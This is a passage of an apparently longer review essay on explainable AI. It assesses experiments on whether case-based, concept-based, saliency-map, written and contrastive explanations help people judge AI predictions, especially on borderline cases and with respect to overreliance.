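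Cummins and Bridge used data collected from 127 people in Dublin pubs on one evening in February 2005. The data included each person's sex, weight, last meal, units drunk, hours of drinking and breathalyser result. Thirty staff and students from the researchers' department then saw drinkers with their labels, each accompanied by two precedents chosen by different methods, and said which precedent better convinced them of the label. When the choice was between Sim-Miss and the older method of expert curves, 27 preferred the Sim-Miss precedent, 2 preferred the other and 1 had no preference. Sixteen of the 30 had already heard about marginal precedents, but the other 14 also favoured Sim-Miss, by 13 to 1.

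We can learn little from that result about marginal precedents, because both methods look for them. Cummins and Bridge also concede that their curves may have been wrong for this task. More importantly, they showed only correct labels, so the experiment could not test whether a good precedent would also persuade people to accept a wrong label. The informants made no decisions of their own, no group saw the label alone, and the researchers did not select drinkers near the limit.

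Cummins and Bridge, who invented KLEOR, point out two problems with it near the limit. The first is that a single persuasive precedent can hide a close vote. If two neighbours with a similarity of 0.40 each vote "over" and one with a similarity of 0.75 votes "under", "over" wins by only 0.80 to 0.75. Cummins and Bridge call an explanation that hides this misleading at best and possibly dangerous. They suggest showing a precedent for each competing label, much as Fok and Weld suggested showing the path to every exit of the maze. The second problem is that mislabelled cases tend to lie at the edge of their class, where KLEOR looks for precedents, so the most persuasive precedent may itself be mislabelled.

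There may also be no suitable precedent. The closer a case is to the boundary, the less room there is between them for another case. In a test on the Dublin data, Sim-Miss found no precedent for 20 percent of drinkers, and the strictest version found none for 41 percent. In those cases, the software used the nearest neighbour with the same label instead.

### Similar cases for models that do not compare cases

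The Dublin classifier labelled people by comparing them with earlier drinkers, so a precedent was a natural way to explain its answer. Most classifiers don't work this way. A neural network that scores moles, for example, does not look up old moles to score a new one. *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) argues that developers should not explain such models with similar cases, because the explanation implies a method that the model doesn't use. This is the faithfulness objection applied to examples. Cummins and Bridge admit that it also applies slightly to KLEOR, since the case shown on the screen need not be one of those used to classify the person.

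Dodge also argues that people dislike these explanations. Two earlier experiments compared four kinds of written explanation for decisions about individuals, and the case-based kind got the worst ratings in both. One experiment used predictions of reoffending. A typical case-based explanation there was that the training data contained 10 people identical to Iliana, the person being assessed, 6 of whom had reoffended. Participants judged this kind the least fair. Some felt that it told them little about how the algorithm worked, and others that there were too few matching cases or that the majority was too narrow. Dodge calls an explanation self-refuting when fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted, which was true for 16 percent of the test cases.

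A self-refuting explanation is unpersuasive, but it could be a useful warning. Someone deciding about Iliana can tell from "6 of 10" that the prediction is shaky. A marginal precedent would have shown one person with fewer risk factors who reoffended and omitted the four people who did not. The precedent would probably be more convincing, which is a reason to be cautious about using it in a borderline case.

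Dodge also criticises explanations that show only a "similar" case, because they don't tell people how close the case is to the decision boundary. Far from the boundary, a case can differ noticeably from its neighbours and still have the same label, but near it a small difference may be enough to change the label. Dodge prefers explanations that refer to the boundary, such as counterfactual ones that vary a person's age or record. The criticism applies less to KLEOR, which uses the boundary to choose its precedent.

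The low ratings conflict with older research, cited by Cummins and Bridge, in which users favoured precedents over rules, but the questions were different. A precedent may convince people that a drinker is over the limit and still seem an unfair basis for judging a defendant. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, also found that preferences depend on the person and the situation. They had lay people rate six styles of written explanation for decisions such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. Two styles described similar cases, three contrasted the outcome with an alternative and one listed all the causes. Overall, contrasts were neither the most preferred nor the easiest to understand, although researchers often recommend them because people use them when they explain things to each other. The decisions were in written scenarios, and participants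 did not have to judge whether the AI was right.

### Railway danger and the wrong kind of precision

Concept-based explanations often consist of several images that share a feature the model used, without naming the feature, so people may have to work it out for themselves. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how people interpret such images. Thirty-three participants saw 60 photographs of people near railway tracks, each labelled "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Beside each photograph were five smaller images that supposedly showed what the AI had seen in it. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. There was no real AI, and Müller assembled the sets of images by hand to control how they differed.

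For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, the five kinds of explanation and their average ratings across all photographs were:

| What the five images showed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| People standing on tracks (the same wrong action each time) | 56.6 |
| People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothing | 31.9 |

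Müller expected participants to value images of people doing various things on tracks, because these suggest that the AI has grasped a general idea, being on the tracks, that it could apply to new scenes. Five images of people standing suggest instead that it mistook walking for standing. Participants rated the two about equally, so they did not distinguish a generalisation from an error. Ratings dropped sharply when the images did not preserve people's position relative to the tracks. In explaining their ratings, some participants complained that the images were too imprecise, but nobody complained that they were too precise.

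Ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the AI's label. Participants who agreed that a scene was dangerous gave the AI 44.3 points even when its images matched only the clothing, while those who disagreed gave it 40.7 points even when the images matched perfectly. For the label "not dangerous", the corresponding ratings were 50.5 and 33.1. A high rating may therefore reflect agreement with the label more than the quality of the explanation.

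In a follow-up, Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, examined whether people notice that an AI relies on something irrelevant. Their method rests on a simple inference. If the AI uses a feature, that feature will be the same in all five images, and if the AI ignores it, the feature will vary. Five images with the same background therefore suggest that the AI uses the background to judge danger, and such an AI could fail at another location. Fifty-nine participants rated a simulated AI in 128 trials. Each of four features either stayed the same as in the photograph or varied across the images:

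| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants gave the AI higher ratings when its images kept the three relevant features, and distance mattered most. Keeping the background constant made no statistically significant difference overall. Of the 59 participants, 40 rated constant and varied backgrounds within five points of each other, 14 favoured constant backgrounds and 5 favoured varied ones, although an instruction video had warned that overly similar images could be a bad sign. When the images got the distance wrong, and so missed what made the scene dangerous, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

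Müller and Klausing suspect that participants answered an easier question than the task required. They may have asked which features matter for danger, decided that the background doesn't, and ignored it. To detect the flaw, they would have had to ask why the background kept repeating. This casts doubt on the idea that people can use their own knowledge to catch a model relying on the wrong thing. A doctor who sees five past melanomas, each with a hair across the picture, may ignore the hairs for the same reason. The flaw may be easier to detect when the images isolate one suspicious feature, such as a watermark on a medical scan. Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which such images helped people recognise a biased model.

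Neither railway study selected borderline scenes, although "dangerous" is a vague category and even train drivers disagree about it. Both studies collected ratings from people who were not railway experts, and neither included a condition that showed the label without an explanation. Participants judged whether each label was right before they saw the explanation, so the explanation could not have improved that judgement.

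### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians' preferences do not clearly favour explanations in human terms. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia reviewed predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed admission. Each clinician saw ten real patients, with three explanations for each. One was a SHAP chart of feature weights. Another was a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, which people can read as if-then rules. The third came from a Bayesian network, which models how features and outcomes depend on each other. The clinicians rated how easy each explanation was to understand and how much it helped them decide.

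The SHAP chart did best on both questions and was the overall favourite. It shows what the model computed, but uses features every doctor knows, such as age and breathing difficulties. Infectious disease specialists preferred it for 72 percent of patients. Emergency doctors preferred it for 44 percent and the tree for 36 percent, and one said the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors already have in mind. The chart was also the quickest to read. Two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on it and more than 30 on the tree.

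The clinicians agreed with 86 percent of the predictions, although the researchers had deliberately made half of them wrong. They must have accepted at least 72 percent of the wrong predictions, even if they accepted every correct one. They had said the explanations helped them decide, but their answers show little sign that they could tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

The 72 percent is not clear evidence of overreliance. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision about the patient, which was itself made under pressure during the pandemic. Bergomi and colleagues think many of these patients were borderline, because the two clinicians who thought aloud seemed to find them harder, but nobody rated the difficulty of the cases. Clinicians always saw the correct predictions first, which may have built up their trust. They gave their verdict after seeing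 all three explanations, and no comparison group saw the label alone, so the agreement can't be attributed to any one explanation, or to explanations at all.

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 studies with 689 interviewees and 402 focus-group participants, including patients, researchers and healthcare leaders. Most of the studies discussed hypothetical systems. People wanted explainability, but also accuracy, proper validation and evidence that the software would change what happens to patients. One doctor said a good randomised trial would be enough to establish trust, which is close to Ghassemi and colleagues' position. In a study of software that detects sepsis, clinicians were generally willing to trust a system they did not fully understand.

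One doctor's complaint illustrates the weakness of highlighted areas. When the software pointed to some tissue, the doctor objected, "It looks just like the tissue over here, which is perfectly normal." In line with Müller's ratings, a data scientist predicted that clinicians would find an AI useful when it agreed with them and distrust it when it did not. Researchers can learn from interviews why doctors adopt or ignore a system, but they need a reader study to find out whether doctors who trust it more also diagnose better.

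### When people override an AI

A few studies record both which explanations people prefer and how well they decide. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions with an AI. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone decided 16 cases alone, then decided them again with the AI's label and an explanation. The explanation was a set of feature weights for eight cases and a pair of examples for the other eight. The examples were the two most similar people in the training data, each shown with the AI's label and the true answer.

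The recordings revealed three ways in which people came to reject the AI's label:

- They already had a confident answer of their own. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn good money and simply ignored the AI.
- They disagreed with the explanation, for instance because it gave too little weight to age. Sometimes the disagreement was trivial and the label they rejected was correct.
- They saw signs that the AI was unreliable, most obviously when it had mislabelled both of the similar people.

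In a borderline case, the decision-maker often has no confident answer and so cannot use the first way. Participants who felt unsure checked the explanation more closely for faults and tended to accept the label if they found none. An explanation with no apparent faults may therefore lead an undecided person to accept the AI's label, whether or not it is right.

The third way worked very well with examples. In the published counts, participants got 20 of 23 decisions right when the AI was wrong and had also mislabelled both similar people. When the AI was wrong but had labelled both similar people correctly, they got only 9 of 33 right. In the cases participants saw, whenever the AI had mislabelled both similar people, it was also wrong about the new case. Much of the benefit of examples may therefore have come from the AI's record on similar cases rather than from the resemblance itself.

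Feature weights could also have warned participants. When the weights for and against a label nearly balance, the case is probably close to the decision boundary. Participants rarely noticed this balance, and it would have been a poor guide to errors because the AI labelled many such cases correctly.

Participants were right about 71 percent of the time on both tasks when they saw examples. With feature weights, they were right 60.6 percent of the time on income and 64.4 percent on professions, compared with 61.1 and 60.0 percent when they worked alone. The AI was right on 62.5 percent of these cases because the researchers had included extra errors. Yet 11 participants preferred the feature weights, 10 preferred the examples and 5 had no preference. Of the 11 who preferred the weights, 7 had done better with the examples. Several liked the weights because they were easy to take in and sped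 up their reading.

The mismatch is suggestive, but each person made only eight decisions with each kind of explanation, so some of it could be due to chance. Most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. The study had no label-only condition, and Chen, Liao and colleagues chose cases by whether the AI was wrong, not by how uncertain its prediction was.

### Preferred formats and false alarms

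In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 on problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. They kept only problems that the model had solved correctly in all six formats, then inserted a single error into some of the texts. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for errors and later named their favourite format. Reporting an error in a correct text counted as a false alarm.

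| Format | Named as favourite | False alarms | Found the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The most common of several solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

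The favourite format, a plan followed by its execution, produced about two and a half times as many false alarms as plain step-by-step reasoning, and readers were much worse at finding real errors in it. It also did slightly worse on both measures than the direct answer, the closest format here to a label-only condition. When Lim and colleagues asked which format best supported critical evaluation, people most often chose the series of smaller problems, which had the highest rate of false alarms.

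This contrast rests on small numbers. Thirteen participants chose the plan as their favourite, and 11 chose plain reasoning. Each participant checked one text per format, and the false-alarm rates are consistent with 5 mistakes in 26 correct texts for the plan and 2 in 26 for plain reasoning. For the general-knowledge problems, the researchers inserted errors into only two of the formats, so they did not test all the formats in the same way. Participants' judgements of their own performance were also sometimes accurate. Sixteen of the 50 said that errors were easiest to detect in plain reasoning, more than chose any other format, and this matches the results.

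All six formats use ordinary language, so they differ in layout and not in whether people can understand the terms. The problems also had definite answers, which made every false alarm a clear mistake. But with a borderline mole, a doctor might be right to doubt a reason that looks sound.

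## Experiments that compare human-aligned with model-internal explanations

The most direct test of the argument is to show people either a human-aligned or a model-internal explanation of the same cases and count how many they classify correctly. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, did this using examples as the explanations. Because the example that a network treats as nearest to a case may look quite different to a person, they compared examples chosen by an ordinary image classifier with examples chosen by a classifier that had also learned what people find similar.

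Liu and colleagues wanted a single network that classified images accurately and placed two images close together when people saw them as alike. They rejected the option of keeping the ordinary classifier and adding a second model to find similar images, because the examples would then have no connection to how the classifier reached its label.

### How the network learned what looks alike

Liu and colleagues showed crowdworkers triplets of images, each with a reference image above two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. They collected 4,000 judgements on photographs of butterflies and moths (80 people, 50 triplets each) and 2,000 on chest X-rays (100 people, 20 triplets each).

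The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the distance *d* between two lists measures how different the images are to the network. Training makes this total as small as possible:

λ × [−Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*)] + (1 − λ) × [Σ max(0, *d*(*r*, *s*) − *d*(*r*, *o*) + 1)]

The first bracket penalises poor classification. For each labelled image *x*, *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class *y*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.03 when that probability is 0.97 and about 0.65 when it is 0.52.

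The second bracket penalises disagreement with people about similarity. In each triplet, *r* is the reference image, *s* is the image the crowdworker found more similar to it, and *o* is the other image. The penalty is zero if *s* is at least 1 closer to *r* than *o* is, for example when *s* is at a distance of 2 and *o* at 5. If the distances are 2 and 2.4, the penalty is 0.6. If the network wrongly places *o* closer, with *s* at 3 and *o* at 2, the penalty is 2.

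λ sets the balance between the two brackets. At λ = 1 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at λ = 0 it learns similarity but can't classify. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 and called the resulting network "human-compatible". Both networks were versions of ResNet-18, a small image model whose 2016 design is now outdated. On new triplets of butterflies and moths, the human-compatible network used in the experiment agreed with people 71 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the ordinary one.

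Crowdworkers sometimes chose an image from the wrong class, such as a moth that looked more like the reference butterfly than another butterfly did. These answers made up 16 percent of the butterfly triplets and 21 percent of the X-ray triplets. Liu and colleagues also trained versions without them and used one of these versions in the butterfly experiment. The discarded answers involve images that look like they belong to the wrong class, which are probably among the harder ones to classify.

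### Neutral and persuasive examples

In the main experiments by Liu and colleagues, crowdworkers classified images with two examples beside each, one from each class. They never saw the AI's label. Neutral support shows the nearest example from each class and leaves the person to compare them. Persuasive support shows the nearest example from the class that the AI predicts and the farthest one from the other class, so usually only one of them resembles the image. Another group saw a random example from each class. Liu and colleagues used persuasive support to check how well a network had captured the way people judge similarity, but they advise against using it in practice because it can lead people to accept wrong answers.

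| Examples shown | Correct, butterflies and moths | Correct, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, human-compatible network | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Neutral, ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Persuasive, human-compatible network | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Persuasive, ordinary network | 79.5% | 77.0% |

With neutral support, human-compatible examples beat the ordinary network's examples by 34.8 percentage points on butterflies and moths and by 15.3 points on X-rays. Random examples are the fairer comparison, because the ordinary network's examples did worse than random ones on butterflies and moths and no better on X-rays (p = 0.39). Human-compatible examples beat random ones by 17.8 points on butterflies and moths and by 13.2 points on X-rays.

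Participants didn't see the AI's label, so they can't have improved by following it. This result is therefore stronger evidence than the experiment with fake hotel reviews, where even random shading raised accuracy.

### What the gains depended on

Participants may have done well on the butterflies and moths without learning how the two differ. Each class contained only two species. If the species are equally common, a random example from the correct class shows the same species as the photograph half the time. People who choose whichever example looks more like the photograph would get those cases right. In the other half, neither example matches, and they would have to guess. Overall, they would be right 75 percent of the time, close to the observed 77.5 percent. If this conjecture is right, the human-compatible examples helped mostly by showing the right species. The X-ray result is more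 informative about difficult decisions, although those participants were also laypeople, with only a short introduction to reading chest X-rays.

Liu and colleagues did not select borderline images in either experiment. The ordinary classifier was right on 97.3 percent of the X-rays and 97.5 percent of the butterflies and moths, where it made one error in 40 photographs. A test with one error can hardly show whether examples help people catch the AI's mistakes. The study also had no condition in which people saw only the AI's label. Someone who always followed the X-ray labels would have been right about 97 percent of the time, 18 points more often than people with the best neutral examples.

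Liu and colleagues suggest that neutral support could be especially useful for confusing cases near the decision boundary, because it focuses attention on small differences between images that are close together. But they also warn that when a case is too close to the boundary, it and both examples may look the same to a person, making the support useless. More distant examples might then make the relevant difference easier to see.

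People only slightly preferred the examples that helped them. Thirty people compared the two networks' nearest examples from the predicted class and chose the human-compatible one as more similar to the image 53 percent of the time, which was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.04). For X-rays, 50 people chose it 52 percent of the time, which was not significant. A designer relying on these judgements would have expected little difference in accuracy. But the comparison left out the example from the other class. In the main task, people saw an example from each class, and their decisions depended on which looked closer to the image.

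The network also has only one measure of similarity, whereas people judge similarity differently in different contexts. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts psychologists' dispute over this. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that distances can't represent human similarity, partly because people's judgements depend on context. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can work well if each dimension is weighted to suit the context. Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers only which image looked more similar, so two X-rays might have seemed alike because both were dark. A radiologist looking for pneumonia would give brightness less weight. They acknowledge that crowdworkers may have judged by superficial features, and they expect their method to help experts too, but they did not test any experts.

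The first author's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024), covers the same two experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

### When appearance is a poor guide

Before testing people, Liu and colleagues simulated a person sorting pictures of two kinds of invented insect. An insect's class depended on the size of its head and body, but not on its tail length or texture. By changing how much weight the simulated person gave each feature, they varied how often insects that looked alike to that person belonged to the same class. They then trained the human-compatible network on the simulated person's similarity judgements.

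| How often the most similar insect had the same class | Correct with neutral examples, ordinary network | Correct with neutral examples, human-compatible network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3% | 75.9% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% |

In the first row, the simulated person noticed only the tail and texture, and the human-compatible examples gave almost no advantage. Their advantage was greater when the person noticed features that mattered.

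When shown persuasive examples from the human-compatible network, the simulated person was right every time, even when blind to every relevant feature. The network classified these insects perfectly, and its examples led the person to its answer. If the network had been wrong, its examples would have led the person to the wrong answer in the same way.

Discarding the triplets whose answers conflict with the class labels could give the network extra information about the classes, which might explain the benefit. To test this in the simulation, Liu and colleagues trained one network on triplets in which both candidates came from the same class, so the answers carried no information about class. The simulated person's accuracy was 96.0 percent, about the same as with the filtered triplets. With triplets built from the class labels alone, accuracy fell to 72.3 percent, well below the 89.7 percent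 with the ordinary network. In the simulation, at least, the benefit came from the simulated person's similarity judgments.

### Maps that match where people look

People cannot always see the features that matter. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers whether photographs of faces were real or computer-generated. Without help, they recognised 66 percent of the real faces but only 52 percent of the generated ones. The generated faces came from generative adversarial networks, which are now outdated, but two of these networks produced faces so convincing that people recognised only about a quarter of them as fake.

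Boyd and colleagues compared detectors trained in the usual way with detectors trained to focus more on the areas that earlier participants had marked as important. Each of 1,260 people judged 18 faces without help and then 18 more with the AI's label, a saliency map, or both.

The maps from the human-guided detectors were closer to the areas that people marked. When people saw the map alone, the average squared difference between map and markings was 0.13, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary detectors. But neither kind of map made people more accurate than they were without any AI. With a map, they were right about 56 percent of the time, whether or not they also saw the label. People who saw only the label were right 59 percent of the time, or 61 percent when the label came from the human-guided detectors.

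This study does have a label-only condition, and adding the explanation map removed the label's small benefit. People generally agreed with the AI more often when they saw a map as well as a label. Boyd and colleagues suspect that the map made them more confident in the AI than its accuracy justified. The ordinary detectors were right about 50 percent of the time on these images and the human-guided ones about 60 percent, which probably explains the better results with the human-guided labels.

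The faces in Boyd and colleagues' study were borderline only in being hard for people, since every face had a definite class and the researchers did not choose faces by the detectors' scores. Participants marked the eyes, nose and mouth whether their answers were right or wrong. People learn little from a map that highlights the same places if looking there doesn't help them spot a fake. The format may have made the maps even less helpful, since each was an animation that cycled through the heatmaps of ten networks over ten seconds.

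People were also reluctant to follow a much better AI. In a further test, Boyd and colleagues gave 50 people labels that were right 90 percent of the time, so anyone who copied them all would have scored 90 percent. These people, who weren't told how accurate the labels were, scored 63 percent. Another group, correctly told that the AI was 90 percent accurate, scored 65 percent.

### Reasons that people write

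A written explanation can name a feature that a map can only highlight, and a small experiment from 2018 tested how much such explanations help. The researchers generated three-dimensional shapes called "digital embryos" in two categories that nobody had seen before. Volunteers learned from labelled examples to tell the categories apart, without being told what to look for. They needed an average of about 760 trials to get roughly 80 percent right. These newly trained experts then classified more embryos and wrote a reason for each decision. Novices used those reasons to classify the same embryos.

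Novices did no better than chance when they saw neither the expert's decision nor the reason for it. They did better than chance with the reason alone, so the experts had put some of what they had learned into words. They did better still with the decision alone, and adding the reason brought no further improvement. As with the faces, the label helped more than the explanation, though here the label came from a human expert rather than an AI.

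Reasons that pointed to a specific part of the embryo tended to help more than those that described its overall shape. Novices can check a feature more easily when they know where to find it, which fits the argument's third premise. But the experts chose what to write, so this pattern may partly reflect which embryos had an obvious distinguishing part.

Neither experts nor novices could reliably predict which reasons would help. Novices' ratings of how understandable a reason was barely correlated with their ratings of how well it accounted for the decision (r = 0.07). Their accuracy fell back to chance when the researchers presented the same decisions and reasons as coming from other novices. Only four novices took part in these comparisons. The researchers drew embryos at random instead of choosing ones near the boundary, and they did not compare the written reasons with model-internal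 explanations.

*Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (Widmer, Sarker and colleagues, 2022) compared human-written descriptions with ones produced by software. Each description listed up to seven concepts, such as objects, that set one group of images apart from another. In one experiment, the groups came from a simple scene classifier's correct and incorrect answers. For instance, one group might contain offices that the classifier had mistaken for kitchens, perhaps because they had microwave ovens, and the other scenes that it had correctly rejected. One hundred people saw both groups and one list, and had to say which group the list described.

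Participants matched human-written lists to the right group more reliably than software-written ones in all four types of comparison. For someone who favours neither answer, the results correspond to about 80 to 85 percent correct with software-written lists and at least 93 percent with human-written lists. Widmer and colleagues had already removed the most abstract concepts from the software's lists to make them more like the human ones.

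This is an objective measure of how well people understand a description, but participants didn't classify individual images or decide whether to accept the AI's labels, and there was no label-only condition. The people who wrote the better lists had looked only at the images, so their lists did not necessarily describe what the classifier had used. A description of the kinds of images the classifier gets wrong could still be a useful warning, like the information about errors that Chen and colleagues suggest adding to explanations.

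### Explanations built from diagnostic reasoning

Experts sometimes have their own notation for explaining a case. Medical students learn to draw a heart murmur, an extra sound that often indicates a faulty valve, as a shape showing how its loudness changes. In aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, the murmur typically gets louder, then softer. In *Diagrammatization*, Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) built a network that explains its diagnosis by drawing the murmur's shape over a recording of the heartbeat.

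The network works much as a doctor might. It makes an initial diagnosis and finds where the murmur starts and ends. It then fits the shape expected for each possible disease to the sound, and uses how well each shape fits to make a final diagnosis. The drawing is faithful in an important respect, because the fit of the shapes influences the diagnosis. The network was also more accurate than the versions without the shapes, which counts against the idea that developers must give up accuracy to get an explanation in human terms.

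Seven medical students then diagnosed a total of 40 recordings. For each, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, said whether they agreed with it, and then saw an explanation. The explanation was a murmur diagram, a saliency map that marked the important moments in the recording, or a saliency map that marked areas of a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's pitch over time). The students said they trusted the AI in 12 of 14 cases after a murmur diagram, 8 of 13 after the map of moments and 5 of 13 after the spectrogram map. Six of the seven found the diagram the most convincing.

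The students were correct about 80% of the time on their own and agreed with the AI on 36 of the 40 recordings before they saw any explanation, so their diagnostic accuracy doesn't show whether the diagrams helped. The AI was right in every case, so trusting it was always appropriate. Lim, Cahaly and colleagues describe the results as formative rather than conclusive, and they did not select recordings for being borderline.

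One student's remarks show how a familiar explanation might change a decision. The student would have described the murmur's loudness as steady before seeing the diagram, but could see the sound rise and fall once the outline was drawn over it. The diagram may have revealed a real pattern the student had missed. But an outline of the wrong shape might influence someone just as much, especially when the recording is ambiguous.

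Another student could not decide between two valve diseases and wanted more tests or observations to tell them apart. A drawing of the murmur shape the AI selected doesn't provide these. The diagrams also leave out information that doctors use, such as the murmur's pitch and where on the chest it is loudest.

Lim, Cahaly and colleagues also argue that if each diagnosis goes with exactly one familiar feature, an explanation that names the feature just repeats the diagnosis. A doctor who knows that a rising and falling murmur means aortic stenosis learns nothing new from seeing "rising and falling murmur" beside that label. The diagram gives the doctor something to check, because it shows where the shape should be and how well it fits.

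### Anticipating a likely mistake

An explanation can use familiar terms and still fail to address what confuses a person. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) therefore contrasted the AI's choice with the answer a person would probably have given.

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, an inactive 62-year-old who liked indoor group activities and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and that people can do it in a group. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

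The software produced these contrasts in four steps:

1. A scoring model based on an exercise scientist's choices picked the best exercise.
2. A second model, trained on the unaided choices of laypeople, predicted the wrong answer that they were most likely to give.
3. For each feature, the software subtracted the second exercise's weighted score from the first's. A positive result was a point in favour of the AI's choice, and a negative one a point in favour of the likely human choice.
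4. GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences and added any background knowledge needed to understand them.

The final analysis included 628 crowdworkers. They answered 5 questions alone, then 14 with one kind of support, and then 5 more alone. The last 5 measured how much they had learned. The AI was right on about 71 percent of the questions for which it gave advice. The scores afterwards take account of how well people did at the start:

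| Support | Correct during the task | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, shown after they gave it | 57% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 56% | 47% |

Contrasts with the answer people were predicted to give taught them more than ordinary explanations did (p = 0.02), but the difference of 8 percentage points is less than half a question on a five-question test. People who saw contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise scored 41 percent afterwards, and the difference between the two kinds of contrast was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). It is therefore uncertain how much of the benefit came from anticipating people's mistakes rather than from comparing two options. The study also doesn't show whether the gain lasts.

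During the task, accuracy did not differ significantly between the contrastive and ordinary explanations, and people accepted the AI's wrong answers 58 percent of the time with both. With AI support of any kind, people were right on only 14 percent of the questions where the AI was wrong, compared with 29 percent for people who answered similar questions without AI. People who rejected the AI's wrong answer often still got the question wrong, because they then had to find the right exercise among the other six.

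The gain in skill supports Chen and colleagues' suggestion that explanations can teach people new signals, but accuracy during the task matters more for the case at hand. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

All the explanations used ordinary language, so the experiment compared two human-aligned formats and no model-internal one. The experiment included a group without AI but no label-only condition, so some of the learning could have come from seeing the AI's answers. Buçinca and colleagues did not select borderline cases, although several exercises could seem reasonable for the same person.

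The design also made the contrast unlikely to expose the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the mistake that laypeople were most likely to make, and the explanation compared this with another wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues think this may be why the contrast did not reduce overreliance. In a choice between "melanoma" and "benign", the alternative is correct whenever the AI's label is wrong, so a contrast would always show the doctor the right answer, but it would still give reasons for the AI's choice.

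## Experiments that vary how uncertain the case is

The experiments described so far rarely selected borderline cases, so they can't show whether explanations help more near the decision boundary than far from it. A few researchers have varied uncertainty, either by making the task harder for people or by sorting cases according to the AI's confidence.

### Mazes that are harder to solve

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that an explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer noticeably easier. Someone who receives an answer can accept it with no effort, check it, or solve the problem alone, and in their view people weigh the effort against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not make checking noticeably easier. For example, when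 people had to answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's reasons took about as much effort as reading the passage.

A hypothetical example shows why difficulty should matter. Suppose a person needs 10 seconds to solve an easy maze and 8 to trace the path the AI has drawn through it, while a hard maze takes 90 seconds to solve and 15 to trace. Tracing the path saves 2 seconds in the easy maze and 75 in the hard one, so people have much more reason to use the AI's path in the hard maze.

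Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often whether or not they saw an explanation. As the mazes got harder, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations reduced this overreliance more when they were easier to understand and when correct answers earned more money. Explanations were also worth more money to people in harder mazes.

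This supports the idea that explanations help more when a task is difficult, and the study included a label-only condition. But a hard maze differs from a borderline case because it has a correct exit that anyone can find with enough time. Tracing a valid path proves that the answer is right, whereas confirming that a mole has an irregular border does not establish the diagnosis. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, an explanation that leaves the doctor most of the work of checking the diagnosis should do little to reduce overreliance.

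### Familiar objects and unfamiliar birds

A task can also be hard because people lack the knowledge it requires. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested laypeople on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of mostly familiar things, and on photographs of 200 bird species. Their explanations show which parts of a new photograph match which parts of earlier ones. The classifier works like this:

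1. It compares the new photograph as a whole with all the training photographs and keeps the 50 most similar.
2. It divides the new photograph into a grid of 49 patches and looks for matching patches in each of the 50, such as a wing that resembles a wing.
3. It scores each of the 50 by its five best matches and ranks them again.
4. It chooses the most common label among the top 20.

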